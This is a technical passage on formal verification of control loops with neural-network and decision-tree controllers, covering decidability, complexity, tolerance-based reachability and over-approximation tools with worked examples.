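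An algorithm needs only polynomial memory because it can guess an initial state that leads to a failure and simulate the loop from there, storing only the current state and the step number. Computing every reachable state can require far more memory. Each step may split a set of states into as many pieces as the tree has leaves, so a tree with eight leaves could produce 8³⁰ (about 10²⁷) pieces in 30 steps. Usually only a few of these splits occur. Tools such as *VESPA* (2026), which divides boxes of states along the tree's boundaries, depend on this.

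### Four neurons per layer

Schilling and Zimmermann's counters can grow forever, while physical quantities usually have limits. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved that reachability remains undecidable when every coordinate of the state stays between 0 and 1. They study ReLU networks of *width* 4, which have at most four neurons in each hidden layer, and feed the four outputs back as the next inputs. The question is whether some starting point in a given convex region reaches a given convex target. The answer depends on the horizon T:

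- If the input gives T in *unary*, as a string of T marks, the problem is NP-complete.
- If the input gives T in binary, the problem is NEXP-complete.
- If there is no horizon, the problem is undecidable.

Whether the horizon T is written in unary or binary matters because complexity classes measure work against the length of the input. A horizon of one million takes a million marks in unary but only 20 digits in binary. An algorithm that simulates every step therefore takes polynomial time if T is written in unary but exponential time if T is written in binary.

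#### Storing a tape in a number

Bournez and colleagues simulate a Turing machine, which has an endless tape of 0s and 1s. They store the part of the tape to the left of the head in the first coordinate, the machine's state and the rest of the tape in the second, and intermediate results in the third.

Writing the tape as binary digits would cause two problems. The expansions 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number, so two different tapes would have the same code. Reading the first digit would also require a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2, and ReLU networks are continuous. Following a method of Siegelmann and Sontag from 1991, the construction writes numbers in base 4 instead, with the digit 1 for a 0 on the tape and the digit 3 for a 1. The tape 0, 1, 1 becomes

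1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 = 31/64.

Every tape now has its own code. Codes that begin with 1 are at most 1/2, and codes that begin with 3 are at least 3/4, so a continuous function can rise from 0 to 1 in the gap. One such function is

b = ReLU(4x − 2) − ReLU(4x − 3),

which gives the first symbol on the tape. The network can then remove that symbol by computing 4x − (2b + 1). For x = 31/64, b is 0 and the remainder is 31/16 − 1 = 15/16, which is the code of the tape 1, 1.

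#### The validity flag

Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not valid codes, because their base-4 expansions contain a 0 or a 2. The network might still reach the target from such a number even though the machine never accepts. The proof would then fail, because reachability covers every starting point in the region. The network also cannot begin by converting each input into a valid code. Valid codes are separated by gaps, so any continuous function from a convex region into them must give the same code everywhere.

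Bournez and colleagues therefore use the fourth coordinate as a flag for invalid digits. Before the network reads a digit of x, it computes an error from y = 4x:

error = ReLU(3 − y − ReLU(5 − 2y − ReLU(2 − y + ReLU(1 − y)))).

The error is 0 if y lies between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, and positive otherwise. The flag then takes the larger of its old value and the error, so it stays positive once it becomes positive. The target requires the flag to be 0.

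For example, x = 0.6 gives y = 2.4 and an error of 0.4, so the flag rises at once. For x = 0.45, the first two digits are 1 and 3, which pass the check. The remainder is 0.2, which gives y = 0.8 and an error of 0.2. An invalid digit that the machine never reads neither raises the flag nor affects the machine.

#### From the simulation to the three results

Bournez and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by using a machine that checks proposed solutions to another problem. The starting region fixes the machine's state and leaves the tape free, so choosing a starting point means choosing a proposed solution. Some starting point reaches the target within the horizon exactly when some solution passes the check. A horizon written in binary allows exponentially many steps, enough to check an exponentially long solution. Without a horizon, a single starting point suffices, and it reaches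 the target exactly when the machine halts.

For the upper bounds, if a short run reaches the target, some short run reaches it from a starting point whose coordinates are reasonably short fractions. An algorithm can guess that point and simulate the network exactly. This argument does not depend on the network's width, so the NP and NEXP bounds also hold for wider networks.

When the horizon is written in binary, the complexity is NEXP for these networks but only PSPACE for the decision trees above. The plant controlled by the trees adds a constant at each step, so its numbers gain few digits even over a very long run. The network can multiply a coordinate by 4 at each step, so the outcome of a long run can depend on digits far into the starting point's expansion. Thirty multiplications by 4 turn a difference of 10⁻¹⁸ into about 1.

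This dependence on tiny differences limits what the theorem implies for real controllers. If the whole loop ran on four 32-bit numbers, it would have only 2¹²⁸ states, and reachability would be decidable in principle. A physical plant does not round its state, but noise would mask such small differences. Bournez and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that the version of the problem with a horizon becomes easier if the network never moves two states farther apart. They also note that a worst-case theorem does not explain how solvers perform on trained networks.

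Allowing a small error doesn't always make the problem easier. For a network of width 4, it is NP-hard, NEXP-hard or undecidable, depending on which of the same three types of horizon applies, to approximate the lowest output over all starting points and all steps up to the horizon to within any fixed error below 1/4. Bournez and colleagues extend the NP-completeness result to networks that use smooth alternatives to ReLU and have six neurons per layer, when a tolerance is allowed.

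### Adding reward as a coordinate

These theorems concern reachability alone, but they also settle many joint questions about safety and reward. What follows is a deduction from them. Suppose that a ReLU network can represent one whole step of the closed loop, including the plant, and that the reward for a step is also a piecewise-linear function g of the state x and the action u. We can then add the total reward r to the state and update it by

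rₖ = rₖ₋₁ + g(xₖ₋₁, uₖ).

The loop is still a ReLU network after we add a coordinate for the reward. This coordinate is an observer, since nothing else depends on it. Each cost or additional reward can have its own coordinate in the same way. For example, suppose a pump chooses its mode every hour, and let m be 1 in fast mode and 0 in slow mode. Each hour, the energy coordinate increases by 1 + 2m and the output coordinate increases by 1 + m.

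Limits on the totals become linear inequalities that help define the target. Whether some run can finish with at most 8 units of energy and at least 5.5 units of output is therefore an ordinary reachability question about the enlarged network. One more coordinate can count steps, so that the target includes only completed jobs.

Bournez and colleagues require every coordinate to stay between 0 and 1. With a horizon T and a reward of at most G per step, dividing each reward by GT keeps the total in that range. The scaled rewards need only a few more digits, so the complexity classes stay the same. Joint questions are also at least as hard as reachability, because every reward could be 0. This gives the following results, where coNP and coNEXP are the counterparts of NP and NEXP in which every no-answer has a proof of the required kind:

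| Horizon | Does some run meet all the limits? | Does every run meet all the limits? Does no run break two limits together? |
|---|---|---|
| Unary | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Binary | NEXP-complete | coNEXP-complete |
| None | undecidable, but a search finds such a run if it exists | undecidable, but a search finds a violation if it exists |

The number of costs and rewards does not affect these classes. In a multi-priced timed automaton without a deadline, however, a large mixture of costs and rewards makes the joint question undecidable, even though reachability is decidable. With a learned controller in the loop, both questions are decidable if there is a horizon, but reachability is already undecidable without one. The results do not cover comparisons with other controllers.

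The same approach works when a neural network controls a timed automaton, if the number of edges taken and the number of network decisions are both bounded. For a given sequence of edges, each total is a sum of the delays, each multiplied by a fixed rate, and the clock values are also sums of delays. If the pattern of active neurons is also fixed, the joint question becomes a set of linear inequalities in the delays. There are finitely many sequences and patterns, so an algorithm can check them all.

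With no horizon, questions about reward alone can also be undecidable, so splitting a conjunctive claim into separate checks may leave two undecidable problems. Suppose each step in Schilling and Zimmermann's construction earns ReLU(p − (s − 1)), where p is the current line number and s is the line number of STOP. This reward is 1 at STOP and 0 at every earlier line. The network stays at STOP once it gets there, so the total reward grows forever if the machine halts and remains 0 if it does not. No algorithm can therefore decide whether the total ever reaches 1, or estimate the long-run average reward, which is either 0 or 1, to within 0.4.

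Discounting avoids this difficulty for reward. If each step earns between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.01 to the total. An algorithm can therefore find the lowest discounted reward over all starting points to within 0.01 by considering only those 66 steps. A claim that the system is always safe has no such cut-off, because a collision at step 1,000,000 would make it false while hardly changing the discounted reward.

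## Continuous dynamics: exact answers and answers with a tolerance

Exact reachability algorithms exist for a few classes of hybrid automata, but most of these classes restrict what happens to a variable when the mode changes, and learned controllers usually violate this restriction. If a small tolerance in the answer is acceptable, algorithms exist for almost any plant and network, as long as the analysis covers a bounded time and a bounded number of jumps.

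### Initialised rectangular automata

In a *rectangular automaton*, each variable's rate of change can vary freely within an interval that depends on the mode. Henzinger and colleagues describe a tank whose level rises at 1 to 3 cm per second when a valve is in one position and falls at 2 to 4 cm per second when it is in the other. Guards compare single variables with constants. Each edge either keeps a variable's value or replaces it with a value from a fixed interval. The automaton is *initialised* if every edge that changes a variable's interval of rates also replaces that variable's value.

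Reachability for initialised rectangular automata is PSPACE-complete, as it is for timed automata. Henzinger and colleagues prove this by translating the rectangular automaton into a timed automaton:

1. Two new variables replace each old one and track its lowest and highest possible values. If the tank starts at 10 cm and fills for 4 seconds, they grow at rates 1 and 3 and reach 14 and 22. If the automaton then takes an edge that requires a level of at least 16, the lower one moves up to 16.
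2. Dividing each variable by its rate turns it into a clock. For the variable with rate 3, the constant 16 becomes 16/3.
3. A variable with rate 0 holds a constant value, so the automaton can store that value in its location.

The last two steps depend on initialisation. If a variable kept its value when its rate changed from 3 to 1, the clock representing it would have to triple in value, and a timed automaton cannot multiply clock values.

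Rectangular automata can also over-approximate other dynamics. Between 18 and 22 degrees, the earlier thermostat cools at 1.8 to 2.2 degrees per time unit with the heater off and warms at 2.8 to 3.2 with it on. A safety proof for these intervals would hold for the real thermostat. But switching the heater on does not reset the temperature, so the automaton is not initialised.

Most learned controllers have the same problem. In Clavière and colleagues' closed-loop model, the command changes at the start of a control period while the plant's state stays continuous. The decidable class still covers some controllers. One example is a decision tree that reads timers running up to 1 per cent fast or slow, because the tree never changes the timers' rates.

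A reward total also changes its rate without a reset, but this causes no problem if the total is only an observer. This is a deduction from the translation, which preserves the sequence of edges and the delays between them. If an observer has a fixed rate in each mode, its total depends only on that sequence and those delays, so the algorithms for cost and reward limits on timed automata still apply. The argument fails if a guard tests the total before the end of the run.

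### Small extensions that lose decidability

Without initialisation, reachability is undecidable even if all variables but one are clocks and the remaining one has only two rates. The earlier stopwatch result covers rates 0 and 1. Henzinger and colleagues prove undecidability for any two different rates, such as when the level in a tank rises at 1 or 2 cm per second.

For rates 1 and 2, their proof represents a counter value n by the clock value 2/2ⁿ, so subtracting 1 from the counter means doubling the clock value. A clock c starts a cycle of 4 time units with the value x and resets to 0 whenever it reaches 4. A variable z resets to 0 at the same time as c, then grows at rate 2. The cycle ends x time units later, when c is x again and z is 2x.

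In the next cycle, z keeps its value but grows at rate 1. After 4 − 2x time units, z reaches 4 and the automaton resets c. At the end of the cycle, c is 2x. Using the two rates in the opposite order halves the clock's value, which adds 1 to the counter.

Two other extensions, letting edges copy one variable's value to another and letting guards compare two variables, are each undecidable even if the only variable that is not a clock has a constant rate other than 1. Timed automata remain decidable when guards compare clocks with each other, but not when guards can also compare a clock with a variable of rate 2. A neural network can easily make such a comparison, for example by opening a valve when the level in a tank exceeds the reading of a clock.

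### O-minimal hybrid systems

Another decidable family allows curved trajectories. It relies on *o-minimal* theories, in which every set of real numbers that a formula can describe consists of finitely many points and intervals. Formulas with polynomials and exponentials describe only such sets, but adding the sine function allows others, because sin x = 0 has infinitely many separate solutions.

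In *O-Minimal Hybrid Systems*, Lafferriere, Pappas and Sastry (2000) study initialised hybrid systems whose trajectories and conditions such formulas can describe. Initialisation is stricter here than for rectangular automata, because every jump must reset every continuous variable, regardless of its old value (*Reachability Problems on Extended O-Minimal Hybrid Automata*, 2005).

Lafferriere and colleagues prove that every such system has a *finite bisimulation*, which divides the states into finitely many groups, like the regions of a timed automaton, such that all states in a group can move to the same groups. Brihaye and Michaux (2005) note that the resets separate the continuous behaviour from the jumps, so it is enough to divide each location separately. Within a location, o-minimality ensures that a trajectory enters and leaves each relevant set only finitely many times.

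An algorithm that computes the groups has to decide whether formulas in the theory are true. Algorithms can do this for formulas with polynomials, but it is not known whether any algorithm can do it for formulas with exponentials.

The thermostat's cooling curve, 20e^(−0.1t), can be defined in an o-minimal theory, but the thermostat is not an o-minimal hybrid system because its temperature carries over at each switch. A typical plant under a neural controller is not one either. An o-minimal hybrid system also cannot track a reward total across several modes, because every jump would erase the total.

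Limiting the number of jumps removes the need for resets. *Verification of Bounded Discrete Horizon Hybrid Automata* shows that o-minimal automata with such a limit have a finite bisimulation, which an algorithm can compute if the theory is decidable. In *STORMED hybrid systems*, Vladimerou, Prabhakar and colleagues limit the number of jumps by requiring trajectories to keep moving forward in a fixed direction.

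A learned controller that makes a limited number of decisions can meet these conditions. For example, if a ReLU network makes eight decisions and polynomials describe the plant's motion between them, a formula with only addition and multiplication can describe every run. The total reward is one more variable in that formula, so an algorithm can decide joint claims about safety and reward exactly.

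### Smooth networks and Schanuel's conjecture

Many controllers use smooth neurons instead of ReLU. A common choice is the *sigmoid*, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) examines when an algorithm can verify a sigmoid network in isolation, that is, decide whether every output has a required property when the inputs meet given conditions.

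If a sigmoid network with any number of layers has rational weights, and polynomials express the conditions and the property, reachability becomes a formula with addition, multiplication and exponentials. An algorithm can decide all such formulas if *Schanuel's conjecture* is true, so reachability is then decidable. Nobody has proved that such an algorithm exists without assuming the conjecture.

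The conjecture concerns any n complex numbers z₁, …, zₙ whose sum with rational coefficients is 0 only when every coefficient is 0. It states that the list z₁, …, zₙ, e^(z₁), …, e^(zₙ) contains at least n numbers that are not related by any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients. Applied to 1 and e, it implies that no such polynomial relates e and e^e, a result nobody has proved.

This matters because an algorithm may need to determine whether two expressions are exactly equal. Computing more digits will eventually reveal any difference, but it can never confirm that the two are equal. If the conjecture is true, equalities between exponentials arise only for algebraic reasons, which an algorithm can search for.

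### Networks with one hidden layer

For one hidden layer, Ivanov and colleagues prove decidability without the conjecture. Each input must lie in a fixed interval [α, β], the hidden layer's weights must be rational, and polynomials must express the required property. Let d be the product of the denominators of those weights. The theorem also requires these numbers to be rational:

- e^b for every bias b (the constant that a neuron adds) in the hidden layer;
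- e^(α/d) and e^(β/d) for the ends of every input interval.

The proof replaces each input y with a new variable that turns the exponentials into powers. For example, suppose a network computes u = σ(2y + ln 3) for y between 0 and ln 2. If z = e^(−y), then e^(−2y − ln 3) = z²/3, so

u = 3/(3 + z²), with z between 1/2 and 1.

The output therefore lies between 3/4 and 12/13, and no exponential remains. With two hidden layers, the outputs of the first layer appear in the exponents of the second, so the substitution no longer removes the exponentials.

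A network stored with ordinary decimal biases fails the conditions on the biases, because e^b is irrational for every rational b except 0. Ivanov and colleagues consider the assumption mild because arbitrarily small changes to the network's parameters can satisfy it. For instance, a bias of 0.7 could become ln 2.0138, or about 0.70002. The exact theorem then applies to the altered network, but extending the result to the original network requires a separate argument that the change does not matter.

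These theorems cover one evaluation of a network. A formula can also cover a fixed number of decisions if polynomials and exponentials describe the plant's steps. But the second decision depends on the output of the first, which puts sigmoids inside exponents again. So even for a network with one hidden layer, decidability over several decisions generally depends on Schanuel's conjecture. If the number of decisions is unbounded, no single formula of this kind covers every case, and neither theorem applies.

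### Loosening the constraints by δ

Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, avoid the difficulty of exact equality by letting the user choose a tolerance δ > 0. They write the hybrid automaton as a set of inequalities and loosen each one by δ, so that x ≥ 1 becomes x ≥ 1 − δ and x = 0 becomes −δ ≤ x ≤ δ. This applies to the initial states, the trajectories, the invariants, the jumps and the unsafe states. A correct algorithm must return one of two answers:

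- "safe": the original system does not reach an unsafe state within the bounds;
- "δ-unsafe": the loosened system reaches a loosened unsafe state within the bounds.

If both statements are true, either answer counts as correct. An answer of "safe" is exact, so the tolerance can cause false alarms but cannot cause an unsafe system to be reported as safe.

The bounds are a maximum number of jumps, k, and a maximum time between jumps, M, and the continuous variables must stay in a bounded region. Under these conditions, Gao and colleagues prove that an algorithm exists for every positive tolerance δ. If several trajectories can leave the same state, the theorem also assumes that at any moment they all satisfy the invariant or all violate it. Without a tolerance, reachability within such bounds is undecidable even for simple classes of hybrid automata.

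We can turn the formula "some run within the bounds reaches an unsafe state" into a number, its *margin*. We subtract the right side of each inequality from the left, then replace "and" with a minimum, "or" with a maximum, "some" with the highest value over the permitted range and "every" with the lowest. The formula is true if the margin is positive and false if it is negative. Because the ranges are bounded, an algorithm can compute the margin to any accuracy, but it may never determine whether the margin is exactly 0, which is why a tolerance helps.

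An algorithm can estimate the margin to within δ/3. If the estimate is below −δ/2, the true margin is negative and the system is safe. Otherwise the true margin is above −δ. Loosening every inequality by δ raises the margin by δ, so the loosened formula is true and the algorithm can answer "δ-unsafe".

This works for any function that a computer can approximate to any accuracy, including polynomials, exponentials, sines and the solutions of most differential equations used in engineering. ReLU and sigmoid networks are also such functions, so the closed loop can use either. Ivanov and colleagues reach the same conclusion for sigmoid networks by turning the network into a hybrid automaton. They use the fact that g(t) = σ(ts) solves the differential equation

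ġ = s × g × (1 − g), with g(0) = 1/2.

Following this equation until t = 1 gives σ(s), so each layer becomes a mode that lasts one unit of artificial time.

This method can also handle reward, since each total is another variable with its own differential equation. The earlier claim that no pump run uses at least 7 units of energy while yielding at most 5 units of output holds with some margin, so the method must return "safe" if δ is small enough. The gap problem for timed automata loosens only the final targets, whereas this method also loosens the guards and trajectories. A loosened run may therefore take an edge that no real run can take, and its totals may be far from those of any real run.

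The problem is PSPACE-complete for differential equations whose right-hand sides are computable in polynomial time. Gao and colleagues' tool, dReach, took 14 seconds to find a loosened run of a quadcopter model with three jumps and δ = 0.01, and 3 seconds to rule one out in a variant. It took about six minutes on a model of prostate cancer treatment with two jumps. It did not finish in reasonable time on one system with only three variables, which another tool handled efficiently.

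### A false alarm

Suppose a tank starts empty and its level x, in metres, follows ẋ = 1 − x, with time in hours. The level after t hours is 1 − e^(−t), so it approaches 1 metre but never reaches it. The tank overflows at 1 metre, and we ask whether it can overflow within 5 hours. There are no jumps, so k = 0, and the 5-hour limit gives M = 5. The highest level in that time is about 0.9933 metres.

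With δ = 0.01, the loosened tank may start at 0.01 metres, its level may differ from the solution by 0.01 metres, and any level of 0.99 metres or more counts as an overflow. The loosened tank can reach 0.99 metres after 3.9 hours, so the algorithm may answer either "safe" or "δ-unsafe". Both answers would be correct, but "δ-unsafe" would be a false alarm.

With δ = 0.001, the loosened level reaches at most 0.9943 metres within 5 hours, below the 0.999 required for an overflow, so the algorithm must now answer "safe". The same is true of any δ below about 0.0033. If the tank instead overflowed at 0.9 metres, the real level would pass that mark after 2.3 hours, and the algorithm would have to answer "δ-unsafe" however small δ was.

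A longer horizon requires a smaller tolerance. For 10 hours, δ has to be below about 0.00002 to rule out a false alarm. With no time limit, no positive δ can rule one out, because the level comes arbitrarily close to 1 metre.

### Robust verification is still NP-complete

A tolerance also makes the complexity of smooth networks easier to state. Bournez and colleagues define a problem in which the user gives a network, a convex set of inputs, a convex set of target outputs and a tolerance δ. The correct answer is

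- "yes" if some input gives an output within δ of the target;
- "no" if every input gives an output more than 2δ from the target.

The problem assumes that one of these holds. Suppose outputs of 0.8 or more are unsafe and δ is 0.01. If the network's highest output is 0.795, the answer is "yes", and if it is 0.77, the answer is "no". If it is 0.785, it falls between the two cases, and the definition requires neither answer.

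This problem is NP-complete for networks with at most six neurons in each hidden layer. The result covers sigmoid, tanh, GELU and most other common *activations*, the functions that neurons apply to their weighted sums. The activation must meet three conditions:

- it is continuous and not a polynomial;
- at some point it has a continuous derivative that is not zero;
- a computer can approximate it in polynomial time, and can also compute in polynomial time a limit on how steep it is over any bounded interval.

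The problem remains NP-complete if the network feeds its output back as its next input for T steps, with T written in unary. The same is true of the exact problem for ReLU networks. A tolerance therefore removes the dependence on Schanuel's conjecture but does not make the problem easy.

### Whether a tolerance evades the question

Allowing a tolerance makes the question easier, but an engineer who asks whether a system is safe may learn only that a slightly different system is unsafe. Gao and colleagues defend the tolerance because physical systems always experience small disturbances. If a disturbance of a reasonable size δ could cause an accident, engineers should treat the system as unsafe. An exact algorithm would classify the tank as safe without showing that its level comes within 7 millimetres of overflowing.

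This reply is convincing when δ matches the disturbances the system will face, but the definition does not guarantee that. Gao and colleagues stress that the loosening applies to the formulas, so the result depends on how the engineer writes them. If x is in metres, loosening x ≥ 1 by 0.01 changes the limit by a centimetre, but loosening the equivalent condition 1000x ≥ 1000 by the same amount changes it by only a hundredth of a millimetre. A single δ may also apply to a temperature, a speed and an energy total at once, so the engineer has to choose the units carefully.

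The reply is weaker for limits on cost and reward. Exceeding an energy budget by a tiny amount may break a contract without endangering anyone, and using exactly the permitted amount is acceptable. Training also pushes controllers towards such limits. The best pump controller under an energy limit of 8 uses exactly 8 units, so a check with any positive δ can falsely report that it exceeds the limit. A designer can avoid this by training the controller with a limit of 7.9 and verifying it against the real limit of 8, but output then falls by 0.05 units.

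## Bounding the reachable states over a finite horizon

Most tools that verify closed loops with neural networks compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every state the loop can reach within a fixed number of control periods, and possibly other states too. If that set contains no unsafe state, the controller is safe up to that horizon. The same method can bound a total cost or reward, but the errors add up from step to step.

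### One decision and many decisions

Marzari and colleagues distinguish *step-wise* verification, which checks a single decision, from *multi-step* verification, which checks whole runs. A step-wise check tests whether any input in a given set, such as all sensor readings within a given error of a normal one, can produce a forbidden output. It needs no model of the plant, so engineers can use general-purpose network verifiers. All but three of the methods in the survey's comparison table are step-wise.

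Suppose a step-wise check proves that a car's controller always brakes fully when an obstacle is within 20 metres. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and braking slows it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 40 metres to stop, so it will hit the obstacle even though every decision passes the check. A multi-step check would find the collision, but its over-approximations usually become looser as the horizon grows.

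### The method step by step

If f is one step of the closed loop and R₀ is the set of initial states, the states reachable after k + 1 steps are Rₖ₊₁ = f(Rₖ). Computing these sets exactly is usually too expensive, so tools enclose them:

1. Enclose the initial states in a simple set, such as a box.
2. Find bounds on the network's output that hold for every state in the set.
3. Compute a set that contains every state the plant can pass through during the next control period, given those outputs, and check that it contains no unsafe state.
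4. Enclose the states possible at the end of the period, and return to step 2 with that set.

If the controller must reach a goal as well as avoid forbidden regions, the last reachable set must lie entirely inside the goal. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) calls this combination a reach-avoid problem.

For example, suppose the water in a tank is x centimetres above its target level, with x between −1 and 3. A controller drains ReLU(x) centimetres over the next minute, so it drains nothing if the level is below the target. With plain intervals, step 2 gives a drain of 0 to 3 centimetres. Steps 3 and 4 then give a final level between −1 − 3 = −4 and 3 − 0 = 3. The true final level is always between −1 and 0. If levels below −2 were unsafe, the controller would be safe, but the method would fail to prove it.

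An overlap with the unsafe states therefore doesn't show that the controller is unsafe. It is weaker even than dReach's "δ-unsafe" answer, which shows that a slightly loosened system is unsafe. To refute a claim, a tool has to find a run that violates it. CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, first simulates random runs. If one violates the claim, CORA rigorously encloses that run to account for possible numerical errors in the simulation.

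### The dependency problem

The bounds on the tank are loose because interval arithmetic treats the level and the drain as unrelated. The simplest case of this *dependency problem* is a state x in [0, 1] with the action u = −x. The action lies in [−1, 0], so plain intervals give

x + u ∈ [0 − 1, 1 + 0] = [−1, 1],

although x + u is always 0. The lower end would require x = 0 and u = −1 together, but the controller outputs −1 only when x = 1.

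In a closed loop, this error feeds into the next step. If x + u is the next state, the second step starts from [−1, 1] and gives [−2, 2]. The interval doubles at each step and reaches [−512, 512] at the tenth step, while the real state stays at 0. Everett and colleagues criticise earlier methods that worked roughly this way, by finding the network's extreme outputs and applying both at every state.

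Boxes can also lose precision without any network. Suppose the plant rotates a square set of states by 45 degrees at each step, so that the square is back where it started after eight steps. If a tool rotates its current box and encloses the result in a new upright box, the box becomes √2 times wider at each step and is 16 times too wide after eight.

### Sets that keep relationships

A *linear relaxation* replaces the network with two linear functions of its input, one that is never above the network's output and one that is never below it. For x between −1 and 3, ReLU(x) is at least x and at most 0.75(x + 1). The tank's final level, x − ReLU(x), therefore lies between

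x − 0.75(x + 1) = 0.25x − 0.75 and x − x = 0.

The lower expression is smallest at x = −1, where it equals −1. The result is [−1, 0], which is exact. This works because the calculation substitutes the linear functions into the plant's equation before finding the extremes. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) uses the same order for networks with many layers. The lines fit less well over a wider range. At x = 0, the upper line is 0.75 too high here, but it would be 7.5 too high if x ranged from −10 to 30.

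A *polytope* is a set defined by linear inequalities, and a box is the special case in which each inequality limits one variable. With inequalities such as x + y ≤ 1, a polytope can also represent how variables vary together. Everett and colleagues fix the directions of the faces in advance, then solve an optimisation problem for each direction to find how far the next reachable set can extend.

*Zonotopes* are polytopes that record relationships between variables through shared parameters. In the dependency example, a zonotope can store x as 0.5 + 0.5a and u as −0.5 − 0.5a, where a is any number from −1 to 1. Their sum is exactly 0. JuliaReach, another reachability tool, uses zonotopes for the network. CORA uses *polynomial zonotopes*, which also allow powers and products of the parameters, so their boundaries can be curved.

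A *Taylor model* describes the current state as a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval for the error. For example, if ẋ = −x and the initial value x₀ is between 0 and 1, the state after 0.1 time units is

0.905x₀ + e, with e between −0.0002 and 0.

If the controller's output is exactly −x, the two polynomials cancel and only small error intervals remain. CROWN-Reach uses Taylor models for the plant and linear relaxations for the network.

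| Method | What it records | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | the lowest and highest value of each variable | all relationships between variables are missing |
| Linear relaxation | two linear functions for each network output | bends in the network's output |
| Polytopes | linear inequalities that can involve several variables | curved boundaries, and directions without a face |
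| Taylor models | a polynomial in the initial state and an error interval | growth of the error interval |

### Splitting the initial set

Tools can tighten any of these bounds by splitting the initial set and analysing each part separately. With intervals alone, splitting the tank's range into four 1-centimetre parts gives a final level between −1 and 1 instead of −4 and 3.

Splitting takes much more computation as the number of variables grows, since dividing each of six variables into ten parts produces a million boxes. It is worthwhile if each analysis is fast. Everett and colleagues report that, compared with a method based on semidefinite programming, linear relaxations combined with splitting reduced the excess in the bounds by a factor of 5 and took 1/150 of the time. They also applied their method to a system with 270 state variables.

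### Carrying the reward as a state variable

To bound an accumulated reward, we can add the running total r as a state variable, as in the earlier construction for ReLU networks. A tool that can bound the other state variables can then bound r too, if it can handle the reward function.

Uncertainty about the total reward accumulates with each step. Suppose the reward in each step lies in an interval of width w. Adding the lower and upper ends separately gives an interval of width Tw for the total after T steps. With w = 0.1 and 500 steps, the bounds on the total are 50 units apart. If the bounds on the state also widen over time, w grows and the bounds on the total are even further apart.

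The width Tw is sometimes correct. For example, a pump's efficiency may be unknown but constant, so it could be at the low end in every hour. In other systems, a low reward in one step forces a higher one later, and adding the bounds for each step ignores this. Suppose a reversible turbine yields 1 unit of energy for each centimetre the water level falls and uses 1 unit for each centimetre it rises. If the level is always between 0 and 1 cm, the reward in each step is between −1 and 1. The total reward equals the initial level minus the final level, so after 50 steps it is still between −1 and 1, whereas adding the bounds for each step gives a range of −50 to 50.

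Adding r to a box does not solve this problem, because a box does not represent how r depends on the level. A polytope can bound r + x, which always equals the initial level. The bounds 0 ≤ r + x ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 imply that −1 ≤ r ≤ 1 for any number of steps.

The uncertainty also depends on how a claim measures reward. If the reward at each step is uncertain by w, the total over T steps is uncertain by Tw, but the average per step is uncertain by only w. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted total is uncertain by at most w(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10w.

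### Separate bounds and trade-off claims

Separate bounds on cost and reward are enough to prove a conjunctive claim, but they may be too loose to prove a true trade-off claim because they ignore how cost and reward vary together. For the imprecise pump, which switches after 0.8 to 1.2 hours, the ranges of energy and output form a box whose worst corner is 6.4 units of energy and 4.8 units of output. No run reaches that corner, but it violates the claim that no run uses more than 6 units of energy while yielding less than 5 units of output.

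The tool can prove the claim with a polytope that has a face along the line the real totals follow, where energy equals twice the output minus 4. A standard box has no such face, so the tool has to include it.

Splitting the range of switching times can also help. If a tool splits it at exactly 1 hour, runs in the earlier part use at most 6 units and runs in the later part yield at least 5, so two boxes prove the claim. Splitting it into three equal parts does not prove the claim, because the middle part covers switches from about 0.93 to 1.07 hours and its box allows an energy use of 6.13 with an output of 4.93. If the claim holds with some margin, a fine enough split will prove it, provided the bounds on each part become exact as the part shrinks.

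The bounds on cost and reward must also refer to the same moment. A set that covers the whole last control period may pair the energy used by the end of the period with the output produced by the start. JuliaReach can evaluate a Taylor model at a single time, which avoids this error for totals at the end of a job.

### Verisig's Mountain Car and quadrotor studies

Verisig, the 2018 tool that turns a sigmoid network into a hybrid automaton, provides an early example of a proved reward bound. Ivanov and colleagues tested it on Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement-learning task in which a weak car must first drive up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. The car's position p and velocity v follow

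pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + vₖ and vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + 0.0015uₖ − 0.0025 cos(3pₖ),

where the controller chooses u between −1 and 1. Each step costs 0.1u², and reaching the goal earns 100. The usual test counts the task as solved if the average reward over 100 consecutive trials is at least 90. Ivanov and colleagues wanted to prove a reward of at least 90 from every initial position between −0.6 and −0.4, with the car at rest.

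Their network had two hidden layers with 16 neurons each. They divided the initial positions into 13 intervals, because the network acted very differently across the range, and computed the reachable sets with Flow\*, a tool based on Taylor models. The proof succeeded for 12 intervals, which cover all positions from −0.59 to −0.4. Each took between 8 and 24 minutes, about 3 hours in total. The proof failed on the remaining interval, and the reward was only 88 in a simulation from −0.6, so the claim was false there.

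Most of these reward bounds follow from the time taken to reach the goal. Since u is between −1 and 1, each step reduces the reward by at most 0.1, so a car that arrives within 100 steps must receive at least 90. Ten of the 12 successful proofs had a limit of 100 steps. The other two had limits of 109 and 112 steps, which alone guarantee only 89.1 and 88.8, so those proofs needed tighter bounds on the penalty for the controller's actions.

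The second study concerned a quadrotor that follows a planned path past obstacles. Its network had two hidden layers of 20 neurons and chose among eight actions. The quadrotor started up to 0.05 metres from the plan in each horizontal direction. Ivanov and colleagues divided the possible starting positions into 16 squares and proved for each that the quadrotor stays within 0.32 metres of the plan in every direction for 30 steps. This rules out collisions, but the proof does not cover reward. Verification took between 11 and 59 minutes per square and about 7.5 hours in total. It was harder than for Mountain Car because the controller switches among discrete actions, and the tool had to follow every possible sequence of them.

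### Current tools and benchmarks

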